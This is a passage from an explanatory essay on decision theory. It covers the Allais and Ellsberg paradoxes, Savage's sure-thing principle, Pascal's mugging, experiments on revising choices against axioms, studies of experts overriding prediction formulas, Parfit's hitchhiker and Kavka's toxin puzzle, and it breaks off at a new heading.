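In May 1952, at a symposium in Paris, Savage presented axioms that imply that a rational person maximises expected utility. During a lunch break, the economist Maurice Allais asked him to make two imaginary choices, one between Gambles 1 and 2 and one between Gambles 3 and 4. Dietrich, Staras and Sugden (2020) examine the episode in *Savage's response to Allais as Broomean reasoning*, using the dollar amounts from Savage's 1954 book *The Foundations of Statistics*.

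| | Chance of $2,500,000 | Chance of $500,000 | Chance of nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Gamble 2 | 10% | 89% | 1% |
| Gamble 3 | 0% | 11% | 89% |
| Gamble 4 | 10% | 0% | 90% |

Savage chose Gamble 1 and Gamble 4, and he expected many of his readers to do the same. The chance of a much larger fortune in Gamble 2 doesn't seem worth even a small risk of ending up with nothing. Gamble 4 seems better than Gamble 3 because its prize is larger and the chances of winning are nearly equal.

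No set of utilities fits both choices. Let $0 have a utility of 0, $500,000 a utility of 1 and $2,500,000 a utility of x. Preferring Gamble 1 to Gamble 2 means 1 > 0.1x + 0.89, so x is less than 1.1. Preferring Gamble 4 to Gamble 3 means 0.1x > 0.11, so x is more than 1.1.

The choices also conflict with what Savage called the *sure-thing principle*. Under this principle, a person should prefer one act to another if she would prefer it knowing that some event will happen, and would like it at least as much as the other knowing that the event won't happen. Savage's example is a businessman who would buy a property if he knew that the Republican would win the next election, and would also buy it if he knew that the Democrat would. He should therefore buy it without knowing who will win. Savage used this principle to support the axiom that states in which two acts have the same result shouldn't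 affect the choice between them.

He saw how this applied to his own choices when he redescribed the gambles as a lottery with 100 tickets.

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 2 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 3 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $0 |
| Gamble 4 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $0 |

If the winning ticket is numbered 12 to 100, his choice makes no difference in either situation. He therefore considered only tickets 1 to 11, where Gamble 3 is the same as Gamble 1 and Gamble 4 the same as Gamble 2. Both choices then came down to whether he would exchange a gift of $500,000 for ten chances in eleven of winning $2,500,000. He preferred the gift, so he kept his preference for Gamble 1 and switched from Gamble 4 to Gamble 3. He wrote that he had corrected an error, although he still felt drawn to his original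 answers.

In a passage quoted in The Big Questions' *The Noble Savage* (2010), Savage said that preferences can in a sense be mistaken, though he conceded that in another important sense they can't, because they are entirely subjective. He described a man who is buying a car for a little over $2,000 and is tempted to add a radio for $93.85, which seems trifling beside the total. The man then notices that he wouldn't spend $93.85 on a radio if he already had the car, and sees that he was making a mistake.

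The theory was only part of what changed Savage's mind. The philosopher John Broome doubts that people can make themselves have a preference just by believing that rationality requires it. Dietrich and colleagues argue that Savage avoids this difficulty because he reasoned from how he felt about the gift. They treat that feeling as no less automatic than his earlier attraction to Gamble 4. The sure-thing principle showed him that he couldn't keep all his preferences, but it didn't determine which one to give up. If he had found that he preferred ten chances in eleven of the larger prize, the same reasoning would have led him to keep Gamble 4 and switch from Gamble 1 to Gamble 2.

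### Why Allais and Ellsberg disagreed

Allais thought Savage's original answers were reasonable and the axiom was at fault. He attributed the answers to a preference for security when one is close to certainty. *A Million for Sure* quotes his complaint that people accept the axiom without much thought because "they do not realize all the implications".

Certainty might matter because of what happens when ticket 1 is drawn. Someone who chose Gamble 2 has then given up a certain $500,000, whereas someone who chose Gamble 4 would probably have got nothing anyway. Savage's table records both results as $0. If the difference matters to her, she can include it in the description of the outcomes, as the traveller did with her hour of fretting, and expected utility theory may then permit both choices. But the difference may have to be very large. Suppose that $500,000 is worth 1 to her and $2,500,000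 is worth 1.2. Before she counts any regret, Gamble 2 is worth 0.1 × 1.2 + 0.89 = 1.01, so Gamble 1 is better only if the regret of drawing ticket 1 would be worse for her than losing $500,000. Some people may feel that strongly. But anyone who wouldn't give up $500,000 to avoid the same regret on another occasion is adding it to the description only to protect her verdict.

Savage's table also depends on an assumption, namely that one draw settles both gambles in a pair. If each gamble had its own draw, he couldn't say that his choice made no difference for tickets 12 to 100. *Reconsiderations in the foundations of decision under uncertainty* (1987) suggests refocusing the dispute on transitivity (the rule that anyone who prefers a to b and b to c should prefer a to c) and on the *reduction principle* (the rule that a preference between acts should depend only on how probable each act makes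 each outcome). Someone who rejects the reduction principle could accept Savage's argument about the lottery and still prefer Gamble 4 when Allais offers it without tickets.

Daniel Ellsberg's objection, in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961), concerns situations in which many reasonable people neither tend to follow Savage's axioms nor wish to. In his best-known example, an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 others, which are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. The prize depends on the colour of a single ball, so no bet is guaranteed to win.

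| | Red | Black | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet on red | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| Bet on black | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| Bet on red or yellow | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| Bet on black or yellow | $0 | $100 | $100 |

An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, but would rather bet on black or yellow than on red or yellow. This combination violates the sure-thing principle, because a yellow ball pays the same for both bets in each pair. No probability for black fits it either, since it would have to be both below and above one third. But people who choose this way can give a reason, which is that they know the odds only for the bets they prefer. Ellsberg called such behaviour deliberate and orderly, and gave a simple rule that describes it. He also reported that some people who had felt committed to the axioms were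 dismayed to find that they had violated them, yet stood by their choices. Later experiments have examined how common this is.

### Adjusting judgements and principles to each other

Savage gave up a judgement to keep a principle, and Allais did the opposite. Many philosophers would say that both were using *reflective equilibrium*, a method John Rawls proposed for ethics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* describes it as the mutual adjustment of principles and judgements in the light of relevant arguments and theories. Rawls began with *considered judgements*, which a person makes when she is well informed and calm and has nothing to gain from the answer. In the narrow version, she looks for principles that fit her initial judgements and changes those judgements very little. In the wide version, she also considers rival principles and findings from fields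 such as psychology, and she may revise anything. Savage similarly thought that anyone who tentatively accepts a theory must study the cases where it seems to lead her astray and decide in each whether to keep her first impression.

Two people can follow this method carefully and still disagree, as Savage and Allais might have done. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon replies that they should find the point where they diverged and ask who made the better decision there. It can help to know what produced a judgement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a 2015 study by Schwitzgebel and Cushman in which the order and wording of cases influenced the judgements of professional philosophers, even experts on the topic. Savage's choice between Gambles 3 and 4 also changed with the presentation, so he needed a reason to trust the answer he gave with tickets over the one he gave with percentages.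 His reason was that the tickets let him ignore everything his choice couldn't affect. Allais would say that they also made it easier to ignore the value of certainty.

The force of a judgement also depends on what it claims. Hansson (1994), in *Decision Theory: A Brief Introduction*, distinguishes two ways a case can falsify a theory of rational choice. The case *weakly* falsifies the theory if someone can go against the theory's advice without being irrational, and *strictly* falsifies it if nobody who follows the advice can be rational. Allais needs only a weak falsification, because his argument succeeds if rational people may choose Gambles 1 and 4. Critics of FDT claim a strict falsification in a case called Bomb, where FDT recommends a choice certain to kill the agent.

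If a case only weakly falsifies a theory, a person may override the theory there. If it strictly falsifies the theory, she must. If most people merely choose differently from the theory, that falsifies it only as a description of behaviour. Hansson expects people to confuse these kinds of falsification, since decision theorists probably share many of their subjects' convictions. Gilboa deliberately connects them in a definition that Dietrich and colleagues quote. A way of behaving is rational for a person, on this definition, if she wouldn't want to change it after seeing an analysis of it. Choosing Gambles 1 and 4 was therefore irrational for Savage, but it is rational for someone who hears his argument and isn't persuaded. The definition doesn't help a person who has heard the argument and is still trying to decide whether it should persuade her.

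### Pascal's mugging with a fair die

Savage settled his case by finding a simpler choice that he felt surer about. Pascal's mugging is harder because there is no obvious simpler choice to turn to. In Yudkowsky's version, one can dispute how likely it is that the stranger means what he says. DiGiovanni (2026), in *How to not do decision theory backwards*, rules out this reply with a version in which the stranger gives you incontrovertible proof that everything he says is accurate. He knows that you will otherwise donate $5,000 to the Against Malaria Foundation. If you give him the money instead, he will roll a trillion-sided die, and if it shows a seven, he will turn the accessible universe into a utopia.

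Suppose the donation would save one life. Paying the stranger instead is worth one trillionth of the value of the utopia, so expected utility theory recommends paying if the utopia is worth more than saving a trillion lives. Someone who counts every life equally might think that such a utopia could contain 10²⁰ good lives. Paying would then be worth as much to her as saving 100 million people for certain. Most people still feel sure that they shouldn't pay.

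The simplest response is to refuse to pay and leave the theory unchanged. This is an override in the strict sense, and it gives no guidance for the next case. Presumably the same person would pay if the die had only ten sides, so her answer must change somewhere between ten sides and a trillion. She could consult her feelings about each die in turn, but they can conflict.

*A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values*, by Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas, describes a dying woman with a ticket that guarantees her one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives her ten years with probability 0.999, then offers 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each swap multiplies the years by ten and reduces her chance of getting them by 0.1%, so each seems worth making. After 50,000 swaps, she has less than one chance in 10²¹ of living any longer.

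Beckstead and Thomas show that every way of ranking such gambles is reckless, timid or intransitive, all of which are unwelcome. If her ranking is reckless, she ends up giving away her certain year for almost no chance of anything. If it is timid, at some point she turns down a gain, however large, to avoid a tiny extra risk. If it is intransitive, every swap is an improvement but the last ticket is no better than the first. A person who accepts an intransitive ranking risks being led in a circle like the dean's candidate.

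### What the repairs cost

One can also change the theory, rather than override it, so that it no longer recommends paying. One way is to *bound* utility, so that no outcome's value can exceed a fixed ceiling. Suppose that saving n lives is worth 10⁹ × n / (n + 10⁹). Saving one life is then worth almost exactly 1, and saving any number of lives is worth less than a billion. If the same ceiling applies to the utopia, a one-in-a-trillion chance of it is worth at most a thousandth of a life, so the donation is better.

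The drawback of this repair appears near the ceiling. Someone who is certain to save a trillion lives might have the option of saving two trillion instead, at a 0.05% risk of saving nobody. By the formula, a trillion lives are worth about 999.0 million and two trillion about 999.5 million. She should therefore refuse, because the second trillion adds too little value to justify the risk. Beckstead and Thomas call this timidity. A higher ceiling would only move the problem to larger numbers.

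Another repair is to ignore tiny probabilities, for example by treating any outcome with less than a one-in-a-billion chance as impossible. The dying woman would then accept about 20,700 swaps and refuse the next, although it is no worse a bargain than the ones she has just accepted. The rule's result also depends on how finely she divides the outcomes. If each side of the trillion-sided die paid a different prize of at least $1 million, the probability of each prize would fall below the threshold, and she would treat a guaranteed million as worthless. She could group similar prizes, but then she would need a rule for grouping them. Small risks also add up. If ten billion people each impose a one-in-two-billion risk of death on someone else, about five people will die, although the rule allowed everyone to ignore the risk.

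Hayden Wilkinson argues in *In Defense of Fanaticism* that such costs are worse than accepting the theory's advice. *Fanaticism* is the view that a tiny chance of something good enough is better than any modest good for certain. Wilkinson points out that if people reject it, their choices can depend on remote events that they can't affect, such as what happened in ancient Egypt. For example, if total value has a ceiling, then the more good the world has already contained, the less any further good adds. Opponents of fanaticism may also refuse a gamble even though they know that they would accept it whatever they learned about such events, like a businessman who would buy a property whoever wins the presidential election but won't buy it before the result is known.

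Unbounded utility conflicts with a form of the same principle, as Russell and Isaacs argued in 2021. Suppose someone holds a ticket for a gamble in which a coin is tossed until it lands heads. The ticket pays 2 units of utility if that happens on the first toss, 4 on the second, 8 on the third, and so on. Its expected utility is 1 + 1 + 1 + …, which exceeds any finite number, but every actual payout is finite. So whatever the ticket pays, the holder would rather swap the payout for a new ticket to the same gamble, even for a fee. But before the coin is tossed, a new ticket minus a fee is plainly worse than the original ticket. This argument for bounding utility doesn't rely on the mugger case, so it supports the repair better than the bare feeling that one shouldn't pay.

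### Whether a verdict can be a reason

DiGiovanni's essay, posted on 17 March 2026, argues that the bare feeling that a verdict is right provides no support for a decision theory that gives that verdict. DiGiovanni, a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk who co-wrote *Winning isn't enough*, imagines a friend who has played an unfamiliar dice game at a casino. The friend couldn't work out the odds but felt strongly that he should play, and he concludes from this feeling that the odds must have been good. DiGiovanni thinks philosophers make the same mistake when they choose a decision theory because it gives the verdicts they already favour.

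1. Reasons should justify a choice. A reason is a consideration about the situation that makes an act worth choosing.
2. The verdict "I should choose A" is only a claim that one has decisive reasons to choose A.
3. Any justification for choosing A therefore comes from those reasons, and the verdict adds none of its own.
4. A reason can justify an act directly if it is compelling in itself. One example is that if A would certainly cause better consequences than B, one should prefer A.
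5. People should therefore use their verdict intuitions to discover possible reasons, and then judge those reasons on their merits.

Someone facing the mugger should ask whether a utopia is worth a trillion lives. If she thinks it isn't, she has a reason to refuse, and her utilities should reflect that judgement. If she thinks it is and finds no other reason to refuse, she has only the sense that she shouldn't pay, and DiGiovanni doesn't see how that could count as a reason. He thinks there are probably good reasons not to pay in more realistic cases, including the incentive that paying gives other muggers. He says that if he didn't accept those reasons, he might still refuse, but he would have to admit that refusing was irrational.

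DiGiovanni applies the same method to the dispute between decision theories. Most people feel that one should smoke in the smoking lesion case, apparently because they see no point in choosing an act for the good news it brings. Many also feel that one should cooperate with an exact copy of oneself in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. The reason to cooperate is that the copy will do the same, which looks like choosing an act for its good news. FDT gives both verdicts by identifying the decision-maker with an algorithm that the person and the copy both run. DiGiovanni objects to treating these verdicts as a reason to accept that picture, and would first ask whether a person is an algorithm.

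Some philosophers treat certain verdicts as basic, meaning that they need no further argument, just as seeing a table may be enough to justify believing that it is there. DiGiovanni replies that a verdict, unlike seeing a table, is a claim to have reasons. Scanlon objects to excluding any class of considered judgements before reflection begins. DiGiovanni accepts using verdicts to search for reasons, but he rejects the usual form of reflective equilibrium because it lets verdicts justify principles directly.

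One can accept his complaint about bounded utility without going that far. Norman Daniels, a leading defender of reflective equilibrium, requires background theories to have some support that doesn't come from the judgements they are meant to explain. A ceiling on utility that someone adopts only to avoid paying the mugger has no such support, but Russell and Isaacs's argument for a ceiling provides it.

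DiGiovanni's view also creates a problem for people who worry about exploitation. He grants that his reasoning would arguably undermine most money-pump and Dutch-book arguments, since they are objections to a pattern of choices and don't identify what is wrong with any preference in it. If he is right, the dean's candidate can't conclude that her preferences are irrational just because they would cost her $60. She can still refuse to trade because she values the money.

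### Verdicts as evidence

An intuitive verdict may be evidence that a reason exists, even if it isn't a reason itself. If a trusted doctor says that there are good grounds for an operation but has to leave before explaining them, her statement is evidence that those grounds exist, though it isn't itself a medical ground for operating. A strong verdict might likewise be a sign of a reason that someone can't yet put into words, or of a mistake in the probabilities or values she has assigned.

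The strength of this evidence depends on how often she would have the feeling without such a reason. Suppose she thinks there is a 10% chance that she has missed a decisive reason not to pay the mugger. Suppose also that she has a 90% chance of feeling strongly that she shouldn't pay if there is such a reason, and a 30% chance if there isn't. Having the feeling should then raise her estimate from 10% to 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.27) = 25%. If the 30% were 80% instead, her estimate should rise only to about 11%.

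*How to not do decision theory backwards* accepts that verdicts could be evidence in this way but doubts that they are good evidence after long reflection. People often feel that something is wrong and soon find out why, so they have experience with reasons that are easy to state. They have much less experience with reasons they still can't state after years of thought, and DiGiovanni can't think of many examples of such reasons. He would change his mind if well-designed studies showed that people's hunches about missing reasons were usually right.

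The mugging gives a more specific reason for doubt. In real life, strangers who promise miracles in return for cash are lying, so people are right to feel averse to paying them. The story rules out the lie, but that doesn't stop readers from feeling averse. They would probably feel this way even if there were no further reason to refuse, so the 80% figure is closer to the truth than the 30% one. When a real stranger makes the offer, though, the aversion is a good reason to doubt the probability he quotes.

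Allais's complaint suggests a different reply. The sure-thing principle covers countless cases, and a person who finds it compelling has considered only a few of them. In adopting it, she is partly predicting that she will still find it compelling in the others, and a recommendation that shocks her in a new case is evidence against that prediction. DiGiovanni says that intuitions about reasons express how forceful we find them and don't predict anything, so it makes no sense to ask whether they are reliable. That seems right for a reason someone weighs in a case she is considering, but less convincing for a rule she plans to apply mechanically to cases she hasn't seen. Still, the Allais case also provides a possible reason against the principle, the value of security, and people can ask whether that reason is compelling in itself.

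A person with a good record of how her verdicts turn out may not need to override a theory to act on them. The last of the five travellers checked everything and still felt that she ought to take the taxi. Suppose she had noted, before each of her last 200 train journeys to the airport, whether she had this feeling. She had it before 20 of them and was late for 6 of those, but she was late for only 4 of the other 180. The train got her there in time on 95% of all the journeys, but on only 70% of those when she had the feeling. If taxis are as reliable on those days as on any other, the train is then worth 70 to her and the taxi 89, so expected utility theory itself recommends the taxi. Without such a record, she can't tell whether the feeling predicts late trains, however strong it is, and nobody has a comparable record for trillion-sided dice or for predictors who fill boxes.

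## What studies show about people who overrule axioms and formulas

Savage changed his choices when he saw that they broke an axiom, whereas Allais thought the axiom should be rejected. Experimenters have since put the same conflict to business people, students and online volunteers to see how they resolve it. Other researchers have studied experts who know what a formula predicts and go against it. In these cases, later events can often show whether the expert or the formula was right.

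### From interviews to second choices

MacCrimmon (1968), in *Descriptive and Normative Implications of the Decision-Theory Postulates*, tested a set of axioms essentially the same as Savage's by giving business people problems framed as financial choices. Mongin (2019), in *The Allais paradox*, describes MacCrimmon's procedure for the axiom that Allais disputed. After choosing, each person read two written answers, supposedly from other participants. One contained choices that fit expected utility theory, with an argument like Savage's to support them. The other contained Allais's choices, justified by the appeal of certainty. The person wrote down which answer he preferred and why, then repeated the process with slightly different problems. MacCrimmon interviewed him at the end.

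During the interviews, the participants moved towards the axiom. This shift is hard to interpret, because a participant may hear an interviewer's explanation of the problem as an argument for one of the answers. Mongin also notes that MacCrimmon didn't report how many of those who moved had reasons that matched their final choices.

*Who Accepts Savage's Axiom?* (1974), by Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky, tested 29 people without interviewing them. Participants answered Allais's two choice problems for imaginary money, read an argument for the position they hadn't taken, and answered again. Few changed their answers, and by Mongin's account 17 of the 29 made Allais's choices, which violate Savage's axiom, in the final round.

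Slovic and Tversky then reversed the order and had a new group rate the two arguments before making any choices. The ratings tended to favour Allais's argument, but the choices clearly favoured expected utility. Slovic and Tversky couldn't reconcile this with their first experiment and drew no overall conclusion.

### Asking people which rules they want

In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) first asked 110 subjects, mostly undergraduates, which of six axioms they wanted to follow. They showed each axiom as a simple picture rule, and a subject could either let the rule determine one choice or make that choice herself. For example, if she accepted transitivity and then chose lottery A over B and B over C, her choice between A and C would automatically be A. She was agreeing to apply the axiom mechanically to one choice before she knew what the lotteries were. Prizes ranged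 from $0 to $30, and the experimenters paid each subject based on one randomly selected decision.

Between 82% and 90% of the subjects accepted each axiom. The subjects then chose among lotteries that Nielsen and Rehbeck had picked because people often break the axioms on them. Those who had accepted an axiom were no more likely to follow it. They broke it 30% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had declined it, a difference that could easily be chance.

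In the last stage, each subject saw every conflict between a rule she had accepted and her own choices. She could change the choices, drop the rule, do both, or change nothing. There were 468 such conflicts. A few ended in some other combination of changes, and the rest as follows.

| Axiom | Conflicts | Changed the choices | Dropped the axiom | Left the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A lottery chosen from three is also chosen from two of them | 63 | 78% | 2% | 19% |
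| A lottery with a better chance of beating any given amount is chosen | 194 | 29% | 21% | 49% |
| Preferences don't run in a circle | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Mixing two lotteries with the same third one doesn't reverse a preference | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| Replacing a part that two lotteries share doesn't reverse a preference | 22 | 55% | 0% | 41% |
| The same choice gets the same answer next time | 52 | 79% | 0% | 13% |
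| All six | 468 | 47% | 13% | 37% |

Nielsen and Rehbeck assume that people who changed their choices were admitting that the original ones were mistaken. On that reading, people sided with the axiom in almost four-fifths of the conflicts they resolved. The fifth axiom is the closest to Savage's argument about lottery tickets, since it requires people to ignore whatever the two lotteries have in common. Nobody who violated this axiom gave it up, but there were only 22 such conflicts, all from one question.

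The second row is a reason not to read too much into the conflicts that people left alone. Hardly anyone would defend taking a lottery that is worse at every level of winnings, and the axiom against this was the one that most subjects accepted. Yet they left about half of their violations in place. They may not have understood the explanation, since the three axioms with the lowest rates of revision all involve mixtures of lotteries. They may also have been tired, since in a version where it cost $1 to choose without the rule, subjects left 33% of conflicts unresolved at their first opportunity to revise and 65% at their last.

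Changing one's choices is also weaker evidence than it looks. Nielsen and Rehbeck included the reverse of each axiom, such as a rule that chooses C for someone who prefers A to B and B to C, to find out whether subjects would accept any rule an experimenter showed them. Only about 11% of subjects accepted these absurd rules. When those subjects made choices that broke a rule they had accepted, they changed their choices in 20% of cases and dropped the rule in 35%. These results suggest that people in the laboratory did respond to the merits of a rule.

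An online study gave a less clear result. Nielsen and Rehbeck tested 500 people on the mixing axiom and its reverse. Three-quarters accepted the axiom and one-quarter accepted the reverse. But when people's choices broke a rule they had accepted, they changed the choices to fit it in 31% of conflicts, and the rate was the same for both rules. People who scored below average on a test of careful thinking changed their choices to fit the axiom twice as often as they dropped it (36% against 17%). People who scored above average did each about equally often (27% against 30%). If people always revised their choices because they understood the case for the axiom, we would expect the careful thinkers to side with it more often.

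### Why the results differ

Experimenters repeated Slovic and Tversky's first test with 147 people recruited through the University of Osnabrück, and paid for one of the choices so that the answers had real consequences. Before reading any argument, 87 people obeyed the sure-thing principle and 60 broke it. The 60 who broke it then read Savage's argument, and 32 of them switched to obeying it. The other 87 read Allais's argument, and 33 of them switched to breaking it. The number of people breaking the principle therefore went from 60 to 61.

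These figures largely reconcile the earlier results. About half of the violators in Osnabrück switched to following the axiom, close to the 47% of conflicts in which Nielsen and Rehbeck's subjects did so. But Nielsen and Rehbeck never gave anyone an argument for breaking an axiom or invited people to reconsider choices that already complied. Their last stage could therefore show people returning to an axiom they had broken, while Slovic and Tversky's design can also show people abandoning one they had obeyed.

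The experiments also differ because Nielsen and Rehbeck's revision figures cover only subjects who had already accepted the axiom in question, whereas Slovic and Tversky's cover all subjects. Four of Nielsen and Rehbeck's six axioms have little to do with Allais's problem. For example, someone who gives different answers to the same question has no principle to defend, so it isn't surprising that she corrects herself.

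The Osnabrück group showed that such a defence makes a large difference to how people choose. People can break the sure-thing principle in Allais's problem in two ways, and only one of them has an argument behind it. Before people were given the arguments, neither pattern was clearly more common. Afterwards, 50 people broke the principle in the way that Allais defended and 11 in the other way. People mostly gave up the undefended violation, and many adopted the defended one once they had a reason for it.

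This fits the view that a verdict needs a reason, but it doesn't show which reason is better. Gilboa defines a choice as rational for a person if they would stand by it after seeing it analysed. By that definition, the Osnabrück results mean that obeying the axiom is rational for some people and breaking it is rational for others. Anyone who thinks rationality is the same for everyone will see them as evidence of which arguments persuade students.

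### Meehl's broken leg

Whether to overrule a prediction formula has a clearer answer than whether to overrule an axiom, because experts can compare their predictions with what happened. The psychologist Paul Meehl started the modern debate with his 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. He asked whether clinicians predict better by weighing the evidence in their heads or by using a fixed formula to combine it, and the evidence he collected favoured the formula.

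Meehl also gave the standard example of when one should ignore a formula. A sociologist has an equation that uses facts such as a professor's age and academic field to predict whether he will go to the cinema tonight, and it gives a probability of 0.9. The sociologist then learns that the professor has just broken his leg, after which no sensible person would still expect him to go.

This exception is clear because anyone can check whether the leg is broken, and everyone knows that a broken leg makes an evening out unlikely. The equation leaves out broken legs because they are too rare to have affected the data behind it. The sociologist also doesn't need to rely on her feelings about the figure of 0.9, and would set it aside even if she had found it entirely believable a minute earlier.

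In a decision theory, the same discovery would only change an input, like the engineering works on the traveller's railway. A prediction formula accepts only the inputs on its list, so someone who learns something else has to depart from the formula to take it into account.

People mistake ordinary cases for broken-leg cases, in which an unusual fact justifies overruling the formula. Suppose a formula makes yes-or-no predictions and is right in 70 cases out of 100. An expert reverses 20 of its predictions. If he chooses them no better than at random, he corrects 6 errors and introduces 14, which leaves 62 right. He improves on the formula only if more than half of the predictions he reverses were wrong. Since only 30% are wrong overall, being somewhat better than chance at sensing when the formula will fail isn't enough.

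### How often experts find a real exception

*Clinical versus Mechanical Prediction* (2000), a meta-analysis by William Grove and colleagues, is the largest comparison of experts and formulas. It combined 136 studies in which both had predicted the same things, mostly in medicine and psychology. The formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. They did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the method of analysis, and the experts did substantially better in 6% to 16%. The formulas were still more accurate when the experts were experienced, and their advantage was larger when the experts had information from interviews.

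Most of this evidence concerns experts who replace a formula altogether, not experts who see its answer and depart from it only where they think they know better. Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl describe a more direct test in *Clinical versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989). Clinicians had to identify progressive brain damage from test results, and a formula did this correctly 83% of the time. Working alone, experienced clinicians were right 58% of the time and inexperienced ones 63%. When they could see the formula's answers, the experienced clinicians' accuracy rose to 75% and the inexperienced clinicians' to 68%. Both groups would have been more accurate if they had always followed the formula.

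Dawes and his co-authors conclude that clinicians who are free to depart from a formula find too many exceptions. They suggest clinicians might beat the formula if they overruled it less often, but knew of no adequate test of this.

Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li studied overrides in ordinary workplaces in *Discretion in Hiring* (2018). Fifteen firms hiring for low-skilled service jobs had introduced a test that rated applicants green (most promising), yellow or red (least promising). Managers saw the ratings but could hire anyone they liked. After the firms adopted the test, new employees stayed about 15% longer.

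Hoffman and his co-authors counted an exception whenever a manager hired a yellow applicant while a green one went without a job. Managers who made more exceptions had employees who left sooner. If these managers had made exceptions because they noticed something the test had missed, their employees should have stayed at least as long as other managers' employees. Green applicants whom a manager passed over and hired later also stayed longer, on average, than the yellow applicants who had been preferred to them.

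A manager might reasonably choose someone who would leave sooner but do better work, but there was no sign of this in the available output records. Some apparent exceptions may not have been real, since a green applicant could have turned the job down. But it is hard to see why refusals would make a yellow applicant leave sooner than a green one hired by the same manager.

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), by Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang, examines judges who decide whether to release defendants before trial. An algorithm recommends release or detention based on the risk of misconduct, and the judge can overrule it. The results are hard to measure because nobody finds out what a detained defendant would have done if released. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang developed a method to estimate these missing outcomes from differences between judges who see comparable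 cases.

In the study, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it, and most of them chose their exceptions no better than at random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm. The evidence about what set this group apart is only suggestive, but they seemed to use more of the relevant information that the algorithm didn't have, and to react less to striking events. So some experts can recognise when a case calls for an exception. But a judge would need a record of her overrides to know whether she is one of them, because the other judges presumably trusted their exceptions too.

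In each of these studies, the researchers had to choose what would count as success. A judge who releases a risky defendant because the defendant would otherwise lose his job may be weighing something that a measure of misconduct leaves out. But nobody disputes whether an employee left or a diagnosis was right. None of the formulas is a theory of rational choice, and no study has measured how well people do when they overrule such a theory and the standard of success is itself in dispute. Experimenters could run Newcomb's problem and count the winnings, but this would not settle the dispute, because the two sides already agree about who would win more money.

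The studies are relevant to overrides that rest on a claim about the facts. A person who takes the taxi because she senses that today's train will be late is making the same sort of claim as the manager who hires a yellow applicant, and most of the experts in these studies were wrong too often when they made such claims. But someone who accepts every fact about the trillion-sided die and still refuses to pay the mugger isn't predicting anything, so the record of judges and managers isn't evidence for or against her refusal.

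## When the freedom to override is costly

The hiring managers and judges lost by overriding because most of their exceptions were bad. The freedom to override can also hurt a person who would never make a bad exception. This happens when someone treats her worse because they predict that she will later reconsider.

### A promise the driver has to believe

The standard example comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, a hitchhiker is dying in the desert when a driver stops. He will take her to the city only if she agrees to withdraw $1,000 from a cash machine there and give it to him. He can't enforce the agreement once they arrive, but he can tell with 99% accuracy whether someone is lying. Dying would be as bad for her as losing $1,000,000.

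1. Once she is in the city, paying costs her $1,000 and gains her nothing, so CDT recommends keeping the money. EDT agrees, because she already knows that she is safe and paying would only be news that she is poorer.
2. In the desert, she can work out that she will keep the money.
3. If she says that she will pay, she is therefore lying. The driver almost certainly notices and leaves her there.

Someone who will pay can say so truthfully, and the driver believes her 99% of the time, so her average loss is 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,990. Someone who won't pay has to lie, and the driver catches the lie 99% of the time, so her average loss is 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. The person who pays does better as long as the driver is right more than about 50.03% of the time.

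FDT recommends paying the driver. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that the case has the same structure as Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, because in both cases a predictor grants a large benefit only to someone who will later give up $1,000 for no further gain. Many people would nonetheless pay the driver but take both boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that the framing explains the difference, partly because a hitchhiker who doesn't pay betrays someone who saved her life.

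A hitchhiker who follows CDT keeps the money without overriding her theory, but the power to override a rule would hurt her in the same way. Suppose she adopts a rule of paying anyone who rescues her, but has a monitor that blocks any act that costs money and achieves nothing. The monitor would block the payment once she reached the city, so a driver who can foresee this won't rescue her. Even a 1% chance that she will back out costs her 0.01 × ($990,000 − $10,990), or about $9,790 on average, if the driver can forecast that chance as well as he detects lies. Backing out could save her at most $1,000.

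### An intention worth a million dollars

Kavka (1983), in *The Toxin Puzzle*, describes an offer from an eccentric billionaire. He shows you a vial of toxin that would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. He will pay you $1 million tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink it tomorrow afternoon. If you succeed in forming the intention, the money will be in your account hours before you are due to drink, and you may then change your mind. Unlike the driver, who wants to be paid, the billionaire doesn't care whether you drink the toxin.

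Most people would happily spend a day in bed for a million dollars, and would have no trouble earning the money if the billionaire paid them for drinking. His actual terms seem more generous, but they are harder to meet:

1. By tomorrow afternoon, the money will have arrived or it won't, and drinking can't change that. Drinking will only make you ill, so you will have no reason to do it.
2. You know this at midnight, so you expect to leave the vial alone.
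3. You can't intend to do something that you are sure you won't do.
4. So you don't form the intention, and you don't get the money.

You can't intend to drink the toxin while counting on changing your mind later. Kavka concluded that people can't form an intention just because having it would benefit them; they need a reason to perform the act itself.

Kavka assumes a perfect test of intentions, but the puzzle still arises when the test is much less accurate. Wapner (2024), in *Mathematizing the Toxin Puzzle*, models a fallible test and cites estimates that current lie detectors are right 70% to 80% of the time. Suppose the test is right 75% of the time and a day's illness is as bad as losing $10,000. Someone who will drink gets an average of 0.75 × $1,000,000 − $10,000 = $740,000. Someone who won't drink but lies about it gets an average of 0.25 × $1,000,000 = $250,000. Wapner judges that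 the course of action that comes out best in his own model is irrational for the player, and he thinks we can learn something from this failure about intentions and the limits of mathematical models.

### Binding oneself in time

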